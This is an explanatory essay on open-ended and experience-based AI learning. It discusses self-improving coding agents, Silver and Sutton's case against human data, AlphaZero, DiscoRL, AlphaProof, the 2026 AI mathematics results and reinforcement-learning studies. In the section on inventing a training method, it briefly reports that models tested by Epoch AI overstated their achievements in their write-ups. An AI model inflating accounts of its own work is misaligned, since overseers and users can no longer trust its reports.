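| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

Much of the jump from 50.0% to 78.3% comes from the newer language model, since the later systems started at 68.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists an earlier Huxley–Gödel Machine result of 56.7% on the same benchmark with a different model. The test also had only 60 tasks, so the Mendel system's ten-point gain amounts to six more solved problems, and its lead over the Huxley system is three problems.

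The Polyglot result is stronger, because the improved agent scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 exercises. Without further changes, it also outscored the original agent on two other benchmarks, by 26.7% to 16.7% on one and 55.0% to 41.7% on the other. Liu and colleagues caution that the language models' pretraining data may have included some public benchmark problems.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the Darwin Gödel Machine's public records and found no sign that its agents learn from the failures they are shown. If an agent did, its edit should fix the failure it was shown more often than its other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed that failure, while chance would have produced about 16. A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

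He then simulated a version of the process in which the edits had no effect on average and the system kept building on the ones that happened to score well. The best agents in the simulated runs typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. When the real system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, it never got past 23.3%. These results don't prove that the feedback was useless, since a good general edit might help with every failure equally. Self-editing also clearly helped produce working agents. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced one, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. But selection alone could explain the rise in scores, in which case most of the direction came from the benchmark, which people wrote.

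*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the system more control by letting it rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The system improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots as well as at coding. It also developed methods, such as keeping a memory of past results, that helped when the researchers moved it to grading mathematics. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their main experiments still fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to build on. Such systems do much of an engineer's work in designing an agent, but people still define what makes one agent better than another.

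### Most new things are worthless

All these methods can get stuck on trivial tasks, and a measure of novelty or difficulty can't prevent it. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each arrangement is new and may be just hard enough to learn from, so the agent could go on forever without doing anything worthwhile.

This is why *OMNI* uses a language model to estimate what people find interesting. The system first finds tasks where the agent's success rate is changing, by comparing a recent average with a slower-moving one. A large gap means the agent is either learning the task or forgetting it. The system gives the language model a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and some examples of interesting choices. The model then sorts the remaining tasks into interesting and boring. The system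 multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001, so if two tasks show equal progress, it picks the interesting one a thousand times as often.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Agents trained with the filter did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers themselves had decided which tasks were interesting, so the experiment shows that a language model can recognize what people would call dull, not that people are right about which tasks will prove useful later.

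*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to write new tasks and their environments as code, instead of relying on a fixed set of obstacles like POET's. The system then compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and uses a model to judge whether it is different enough to be worth learning.

Using a language model to choose problems brings back human taste as a filter. The model learned what is interesting from people's writing, so it is likely to be a poor judge of problems that nobody has thought worth writing about. Those may include problems that would teach the abilities open-ended learning is supposed to find. Stepping stones make this more serious, because their value often becomes clear only afterwards. POET's walker, for example, learned a better way to cross flat ground by practising on ground with stumps, a benefit that would have been hard to predict.

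Removing the filter creates another problem, because an agent has limited time and an endless supply of trivial tasks. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer walls of a maze, their robots had unlimited room to do something new, and in 95 of 100 runs none of them found the way through.

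## Why might learning without human judgment go beyond human knowledge?

Human taste can limit more than a system's choice of problems. Silver and Sutton think that human judgment holds systems back throughout training, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Useful human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs aren't in the data, because nobody has found them yet.
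3. A human rater can't reward an idea that the rater undervalues.
4. To go beyond human knowledge, a system therefore has to learn from its own experience, with grounded rewards.

"Experience" means data that a system generates by acting in an environment and seeing what happens. This data has to improve as the system does, because a strong system soon outgrows any fixed method of producing artificial examples. Self-play meets this condition automatically. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million through trial and error. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

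### What human data leaves out

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but they gave no measurements. Developers' growing reliance on post-training fits the claim. Still, developers could keep finding better ways to use existing text long after they run out of new text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, raised its contest score about fivefold largely by making better use of what it had already learned from text.

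The second premise is true by definition, but it proves less than it seems to. A theorem can be missing from every textbook and still follow from axioms that are in all of them. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports Silver's view that large language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written. But a new proof is also a combination of known steps, and the hard part is finding and recognizing the right combination among a huge number of wrong ones. The premise is much stronger for facts that reasoning alone can't settle, such as whether a new drug is safe, which requires a trial.

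Silver and Sutton illustrate what a system misses without such tests by imagining agents trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier periods. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits in nature, and one trained 1,000 years ago through God. An agent trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. An agent that can't do the same would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

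This is a good reason to think that text alone isn't enough, but it gives little reason to do without text. Newton built on Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler had worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations. An agent that could run experiments but inherited no knowledge would start out knowing even less than the people who explained events by spirits. People also made all these advances, so the example can't show that experience leads to ideas people couldn't have.

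### What raters can't reward

To illustrate the third premise, suppose an assistant can propose plan A, which would earn 5 if carried out, or plan B, which would earn 9. An expert expects A to earn 6 and B to earn 3. If the expert's estimate is the reward, training makes the assistant propose A more often and B less often, and since nobody tries B, nobody discovers the mistake. If the reward is what each plan actually earns, training favors B. Silver and Sutton say that relying on human prejudgment usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

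That ceiling depends on what raters can recognize, which is often well above what they can do. Many people who could never write a good novel can recognize one. A system that learns from their preferences could therefore become a better writer than any of them. But it would be more likely to miss ideas like plan B, whose value becomes clear only when someone tries them.

A model can also exceed the limits of human raters while still learning from human data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from human text, but no rater had to approve its methods, and it eventually beat the average human contestant. The third premise therefore counts against using human raters, but leaves open whether a system should start from human text.

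Grounded rewards help only if the system tries plan B. If a model proposes B once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in a group of 16 attempts is about 1.6%. If the model proposes it once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.0016%. A model that imitates people will rarely propose what people rarely write, and Silver and Sutton complain that reliance on human data has led researchers to neglect exploration. But a system that starts with random actions may never produce a coherent plan.

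### Who chooses the reward?

Silver and Sutton say the world is full of signals that could serve as grounded rewards, including profit, energy use, carbon dioxide levels, exam results and likes. The environment determines the value of each signal, but the person training the model still decides which ones count, as Kahn notes.

Some of these signals also contain human judgment. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a language tutor with its student's Spanish exam results, but people wrote the exam, so it is a human benchmark. Likes, too, are people's opinions. People are still involved, but they now respond to the result instead of the proposal, which is an improvement when an expert's expectations are wrong.

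The choice of reward might restrict a system less than it appears to. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that maximizing even one simple reward could produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough. For example, a system rewarded only for a company's profit might have to learn to negotiate, write software and predict the weather. Nobody has shown that this works outside fairly narrow environments, and Silver and Sutton's own proposal lets users combine and adjust several reward signals.

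Learning from experience can also damage equipment. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports on a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. One of the physicists, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, works on an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts magnets to keep the protons on course. A reinforcement-learning system could in principle learn to do this, but a single error could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

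The other physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, but real experiments take time and money. He also thought it would be hard to find a brand-new theory in particle physics, because existing theories already predict some quantities to several decimal places. He saw more promise in modeling how air flows in the atmosphere. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

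The argument works best for games, mathematics and computer code, where software can run and check millions of attempts. It is harder to apply to medicine, although medicine is full of facts that nobody can find by reasoning alone. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug designed with AI would still need slow real-world trials.

### Thinking without words

Silver and Sutton also think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought. A reasoning model can write down intermediate steps in human language and read them back, which in principle lets it carry out any algorithm. But a system that learned how to think from experience might find a more efficient medium, perhaps based on symbols or continuous numerical values. They add that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

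A model could plausibly reason more efficiently in a medium other than words. If it can already carry out any algorithm in words, another medium can't make a new algorithm possible, but the gain in efficiency could still matter enormously in practice. Long division, for example, is much harder in Roman numerals than in ours, though both represent the same whole numbers. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when it was rewarded for keeping to one language, which offers a little support, but that reward only stopped the model from mixing two human languages.

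### When the goal gets in the way

Silver and Sutton want a better reward than a rater's opinion, but Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who devised novelty search, think that rewarding progress toward an ambitious goal can itself make the goal harder to reach. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend the idea of stepping stones from mazes to human inventions. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the tubes' inventors weren't trying to build a computer. Someone who funded only work that looked like progress toward computers would probably have ignored their work. More ambitious goals require more of these unfamiliar steps, so Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting interesting results and seeing where they lead.

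Lehman and Stanley's argument partly supports Silver and Sutton's, because they also warn against judges who dismiss strange ideas too early. But it also counts against grounded rewards. The robots that got stuck in Lehman and Stanley's maze had a grounded reward, their measured distance from the goal, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

AlphaZero is a counterexample, since it reached superhuman strength by pursuing one fixed goal, winning. Self-play probably explains why this worked. A beginner that plays against itself faces an equally weak opponent, so it can win some games from the start and learn from them, whereas a robot in a dead end gets no reward for turning back.

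Stanley and Lehman accept that goals can work well when they are modest or when the stepping stones are already in place. This makes their claim hard to test, because nobody can reliably measure how close a goal is before someone achieves it. They could say, for example, that the Moon landing succeeded because existing rockets had already brought it within reach. Histories of invention are also a biased sample, because they include the tinkering that led to computers but leave out most of the tinkering that led nowhere.

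### Measuring machines against people

*Beyond the Imitation Game* criticizes using human intelligence as the benchmark for general intelligence, because doing so assumes without much evidence that machine intelligence will resemble ours. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of complex problems in different contexts, consistently and flexibly. No training set could prepare a system for every such problem, so the system would have to explore its surroundings and change how it thinks in response. A test of how well it imitates people could miss this ability.

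Human benchmarks can limit what developers build, because developers work on whatever raises the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, directly used benchmark results to choose which agents to build on. Benchmarks can also limit which abilities people recognize, because a system may have abilities that the test's designers never thought to measure. Even if a definition of intelligence doesn't mention people, someone still has to decide which problems are complex and how wide a range is enough.

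*Beyond the Imitation Game* also predicts that systems that can explore and adapt may form their own goals and move steadily further from human ways of thinking. It explains how this might happen but gives no example of a system that has done it. The paper calls current models "vast record-keepers" whose intelligence is limited by the data they were given. This description fits poorly with models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved through trial and error.

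OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was a language model that had first learned from human text. An article on the technology site DigiconAsia nevertheless claimed that o1 learned "from scratch", and that future AIs would experiment "in ways we cannot even imagine".

Even a system that did learn from scratch might not have ideas beyond our comprehension. It could discover something nobody had thought of, and people might understand it once they saw it. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play chess and Go, so people must have learned something from them. The conclusion that a system will have ideas people *can't* conceive of needs another premise about the limits of human minds, and Silver and Sutton's four-step argument doesn't include one.

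### The companies testing the idea

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to build a "superlearner". According to Google Cloud (2026), this system would discover "all knowledge from its own experience", from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without human data. The company expects it to rediscover language, science and mathematics, then go beyond them.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn describes as Europe's largest seed investment. IFA Magazine's *British Business Bank and Sovereign AI invest into AI superintelligence company* gives the British Business Bank's share as $20 million and names Google and NVIDIA among the other investors. The British state is also investing through its Sovereign AI Fund, though the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* doesn't disclose the amount. Google provides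 Ineffable's cloud computing on NVIDIA chips. Google and NVIDIA therefore have a commercial interest in Ineffable's plans, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the method will work.

In September 2026, Ineffable gave six new hires the title of cofounder. Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, so this team's best-known success depended on human data. Constantin reported that month that Ineffable had no product. The company's announcements with Google Cloud and NVIDIA that year described hardware and plans, but no results from a trained system.

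Ineffable's backers describe a more extreme plan than Silver and Sutton did in their 2025 paper. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced their firm Sequoia's investment with the words "No pre-training". But Silver and Sutton wrote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and AlphaProof, their example of the new approach, started with human proofs. They hoped to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself with the breadth that language models get from human data. Ineffable is trying to show that a system can acquire that breadth without human data.

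Sutton has taken a different route with Oak Lab, a company he and his former student Khurram Javed announced in July 2026. Constantin quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world.

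That view is hard to reconcile with Silver's plan for agents that learn inside simulated worlds. If Sutton and Javed are right, such an agent could master the simulation and still be unprepared for whatever its designers left out. Silver and Sutton agree that machines should learn from experience, but they seem to disagree about how much of it a simulation can provide.

### The case for starting with human data

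Jeff Clune, who helped create POET, OMNI and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also wants AI to keep inventing, but he would start with models trained on giant human datasets. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could write, but a foundation model can learn in a few months much of what people have written. An open-ended search can start from that knowledge and use it to skip many trivial tasks.

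Harris quotes Silver as objecting that giving a machine what people already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. In NVIDIA's announcement, Silver called building systems that know what people know the "easier problem" and building systems that discover new knowledge the "harder" one. But solving the easier problem may help with the harder one, as it does for human scientists, who usually study for years before they discover anything.

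How much human data helps probably depends on the subject. Random moves in Go still produce a winner, so a program can start learning from its first game. Random characters almost never form a working program or a valid proof, so a system that starts without human data would need a long series of very easy problems before it could attempt anything useful. A language model can skip most of that series, but it also starts with human habits, which may cause it to produce the most unusual ideas too rarely for a reward to reinforce them. Clune's approach depends on whether further training can overcome those habits, while Silver's requires a machine to rediscover language, mathematics and science before funding runs out.

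## What have systems trained with little human input discovered, and where did they stop?

Ineffable's superlearner has no results yet, but other researchers have removed various kinds of human input from training. Their results are easiest to compare if we start with the systems that people helped least.

### A world without a reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world whose agents get no human data, task or reward. It resembles Tierra, but its populations can exceed 60,000. The agents live on a grid of land and water. Each has a small neural network, random at first, that turns what it senses into an action, such as stepping forward, eating, attacking or reproducing. An agent that gathers enough water, energy and biomass (the material of its body) can produce a copy of itself with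 small random changes to the network, which is the only way networks change. Agents that are better at gathering leave more copies, so their behavior spreads.

On a map with a beach, agents that had no sense of direction drove themselves to extinction. In one run, they kept wandering out of the sea and dying on land because they couldn't find their way back. Their biomass stayed there, and by step 50,000 the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, leaving too little in the water to feed a large population. The last agent died at about step 185,000.

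A run in which the agents had a compass began the same way. But at around step 150,000, some of them started walking inland to eat and back to the sea to drink. They cleared the beach within another 50,000 steps, and the population survived until the run ended at step 2 million. Soros and Stanley had proposed that in an open-ended world, new individuals must create new ways to survive. In this run, agents created one when they died, by leaving food where only agents that could find their way back to the sea could use it.

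Agents with a compass evolved this behavior in all four runs on every beach map of at least 256 × 256 squares. On smaller maps, populations were more likely to die out. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, said that a larger population is less likely to "get wiped out by something pathological early on" (quoted in John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*). The behavior also evolved in all four runs on an island, but in only two around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that this is because walking straight east or west always leads off an island into water, while no rule that easy works around a lake. If so, the agents probably evolved a simple rule of thumb.

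In another experiment, agents that could see the squares around them moved less and ate more than blind agents, and about three-quarters of their attacks were fatal. Blind agents sometimes matched that kill rate when they crowded together, so the rate alone doesn't show that the sighted agents had learned to hunt.

Foraging and predation evolved even though neither was rewarded. But the designers had supplied the compass, the attack and the rule that a dead agent's resources stay where it fell. Evolution only shaped when agents used them. The agents couldn't have evolved to remember where they had been, because their networks have no memory. In the beach run with the compass, little changed in the last 1.8 million steps, much as AdA leveled off after a month. Walsman told John "we don't know yet" what it would take to evolve something like an octopus, or whether that needs a larger world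 or a better-designed one.

### Games with nothing but the rules

Unlike those agents, AlphaGo Zero had a goal and a perfect simulator to practice in. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, partly on human games.

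A longer run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that this version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The match is a better test of the value of human data, because Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. Master also used some features that people had designed by hand, so the match shows that a program could become stronger without either human games or those features, but not how much the human games alone mattered.

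The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves, and compared it with the network from the three-day run:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It predicted the outcomes of professional games more accurately but the professionals' moves less accurately, so a test of how well each network imitated experts would have ranked the weaker player first.

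Human players already knew much of what AlphaGo Zero found. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. People learn early about ladders, in which one player chases another's stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later.

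AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games:

| Game | Program it overtook during training | Training time needed | Later 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

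These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. But AlphaZero won while searching fewer positions than its opponents. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

Silver and colleagues found that during training, AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the chess openings most popular with people and played them often. People therefore can't prefer these openings only out of habit or fashion. A system that learns without human data may reach the same answer as people wherever the problem itself favors one.

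DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, so what it learned in one game didn't help it in another. The same algorithm could learn all three games, but only because people had supplied the rules and a definition of winning for each.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

AlphaZero also learned by a formula that people had written. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had a machine find the learning rule as well. A rule of this kind takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how its network should change. The DeepMind team replaced the usual equations with a second neural network, the meta-network. It starts with random parameters, so at first it gives the agents useless lessons. The system then improves it by repeating three steps:

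1. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by the current rule.
2. The system measures how well the agents perform and estimates how small changes to the rule would improve their performance.
3. It makes those changes, and the agents continue with the new rule.

The team called the result DiscoRL. They first developed a rule on 57 Atari video games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then developed a second rule on the Atari games and those collections, 103 environments in total, and tested both rules on three more games. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some not used to develop it. It also improved as the team added more varied and complex environments.

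The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The researchers found that some were predictions of large rewards and others of how varied the agent's choices would soon become. The system had therefore discovered some of what is useful to predict.

People still chose the games for DiscoRL and decided what a learning rule could take in and put out. DiscoRL also improves a rule through many small changes, each of which has to look helpful at the time. That suits refinement, but it could miss a very different way of learning that does worse before it does better, a problem Lehman and Stanley's maze illustrates. DiscoRL also takes the reward as given, so it can't help choose one.

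### Proofs that a program can check

A formal language such as Lean gives mathematics something like the rules of a game, because a system can try millions of proofs and check which ones work. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. But AlphaProof didn't start from random moves, because it combines AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model (Google DeepMind, 2024).

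AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, about a thousand times as many as the human proofs it started with. People also supplied the problems, so this ratio understates the human contribution. Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements. According to a summary from the DAIR.AI academy, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, another AI system produced these statements by translating about a million problems from ordinary language.

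At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry, a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42. That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

### The mathematics of 2026

Two years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, by making two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI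 shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, so no method can take fewer than about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps for n = 10,000, compared with a trillion for the school method. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works.

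This result also bears on Silver and Sutton's worry about human judges. Experts who expected the answer to be 2 might have given little credit to an attempt to prove that it was higher. A proof checker's output doesn't depend on such expectations, and the November proof comes with a Lean formalization of the exponent.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade.

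OpenAI's public models are language models, which first learn to predict text written mostly by people. If the internal models behind these proofs started the same way, then learning from human data did not limit them as some researchers had predicted in 2024 and 2025, because they still proved results that nobody had proved before.

Silver and Sutton could reply that their claim was narrower. They wrote that imitating people "in isolation" was unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, and they counted DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as a success for learning from experience. A model that starts with human text and improves through trial and error fits their prediction quite well. The 2026 results are much harder to reconcile with Silver's reported view that language models can only recombine what people have written, unless recombination can achieve a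 great deal.

The results are also weak evidence for Ineffable's plan to do without human data, because the systems that produced them learned from human text before further training. AlphaZero learned through self-play alone, but only in games. No system has yet produced comparable mathematics without learning from people first.

People also posed the problems. Djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, so the list couldn't include a question that a machine came up with. The proofs are no less original for that, but they don't show whether such systems can find questions worth asking, which is the ability that open-ended learning is meant to provide.

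### New abilities or better aim?

If a model starts with human text, reinforcement learning might teach it something new or only make it better at using what it already has. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may be an example of the second. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to reconsider its earlier steps, often after writing a word such as "wait". The model may have learned this from the vast amount of human writing it had already trained on, in which people often change their minds, though it looked like a discovery because nobody had given the model examples of it during reinforcement learning.

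A model can also have more ability than a single answer shows. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the AIME 2024 contest in early results. The score rose to 86.7% when R1-Zero answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated attempts to look for new abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

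1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Afterward, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. Its average results would be:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did far better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models could solve more problems with many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained one could.

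Because a model given so many attempts might reach the right answer by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the original model had solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models they studied better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range. The narrowing matters for open-ended learning, which depends on variety. AlphaGo's designers had suspected a similar loss of variety in its self-play network.

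*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum should help because a model can't learn from solutions it almost never produces. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on a hard one to 1 in 50, about 28% of groups of 16 attempts will include a success. There is a precedent in POET, whose walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not.

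The conclusion also depends on how many attempts a model should be allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. By that standard, AlphaZero's first random network could already play perfect chess, and self-play taught it nothing. The researchers answer that their original models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical, and this is a fair reply for contest problems.

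The argument that training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do is less convincing for long proofs, because improvements on each step multiply. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in a million billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof about once in 200 attempts. The model could already do every step, but only after training can it complete the proof in a practical number of attempts.

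The models that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. Training with more attempts per problem helped slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the original. Their results are good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but they can't rule out that longer training, harder problems or a better curriculum would add abilities. The 2026 proofs make it less important whether such abilities count as new.

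### Inventing a method

Mathematicians had already stated the problems that AI solved in 2026, but in research it is often unclear what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as one people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, theirs would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

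The comparison is somewhat harsh, because it measured the models against a human idea that had worked. Most ideas researchers try presumably fail, so a typical human attempt might also have fallen well short. The comparison also covered only one task.

DiscoRL had already found learning rules that beat human-designed ones, but its designers had set the form a rule could take, and the system could score every small change automatically. Epoch AI's models had to devise a method themselves, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. The proof checker Lean would have rejected an overstated proof, but no similar program can check whether a research idea is as good as its inventor believes.

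## Could a machine reach ideas that people cannot grasp?

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. Machines can therefore prove results before people understand the proofs, and in 2026 they often did. It is harder to say whether a machine could reach ideas that people could not understand however long they studied them.

### Three meanings of "inconceivable"

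People who call a machine's ideas inconceivable may mean three quite different things:

| Meaning | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen: nobody had thought of it | Experts' surprise | AlphaGo's Move 37 |
| Not yet understood: nobody can explain it so far | Experts study it and still can't say why it works | A machine-written proof on the day of its release |
| Ungraspable: no human could ever understand it | A reason to think that no amount of study would help | None that people agree on |

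Writers often treat evidence that an idea was unexpected as evidence that people cannot grasp it. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised professionals with its 37th move. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) puts the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 and concludes that AlphaGo had found a solution "outside our cognitive horizon". But those odds mean only that a human was unlikely to play the move, and would play one like it about once in 10,000 similar positions.

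An idea that nobody understands yet is easy to mistake for one that nobody ever will. When people fail to understand a proof, for example, their failure doesn't show whether someone could understand it later. Showing that an idea is beyond human understanding would require an argument about the limits of human minds, and philosophers disagree about whether such limits exist.

### Are some facts closed to us?

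Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a person could learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like to perceive the world that way. He thought there could also be facts that people would never comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because our minds can't form the necessary concepts. In his view, a fact could exist without anyone knowing it. Transfinite numbers, he wrote, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

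In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asked readers to imagine a world where everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. Nobody there could understand Maxwell's equations or general relativity, but both would still be true. Beings with greater abilities than ours might similarly understand truths that we cannot.

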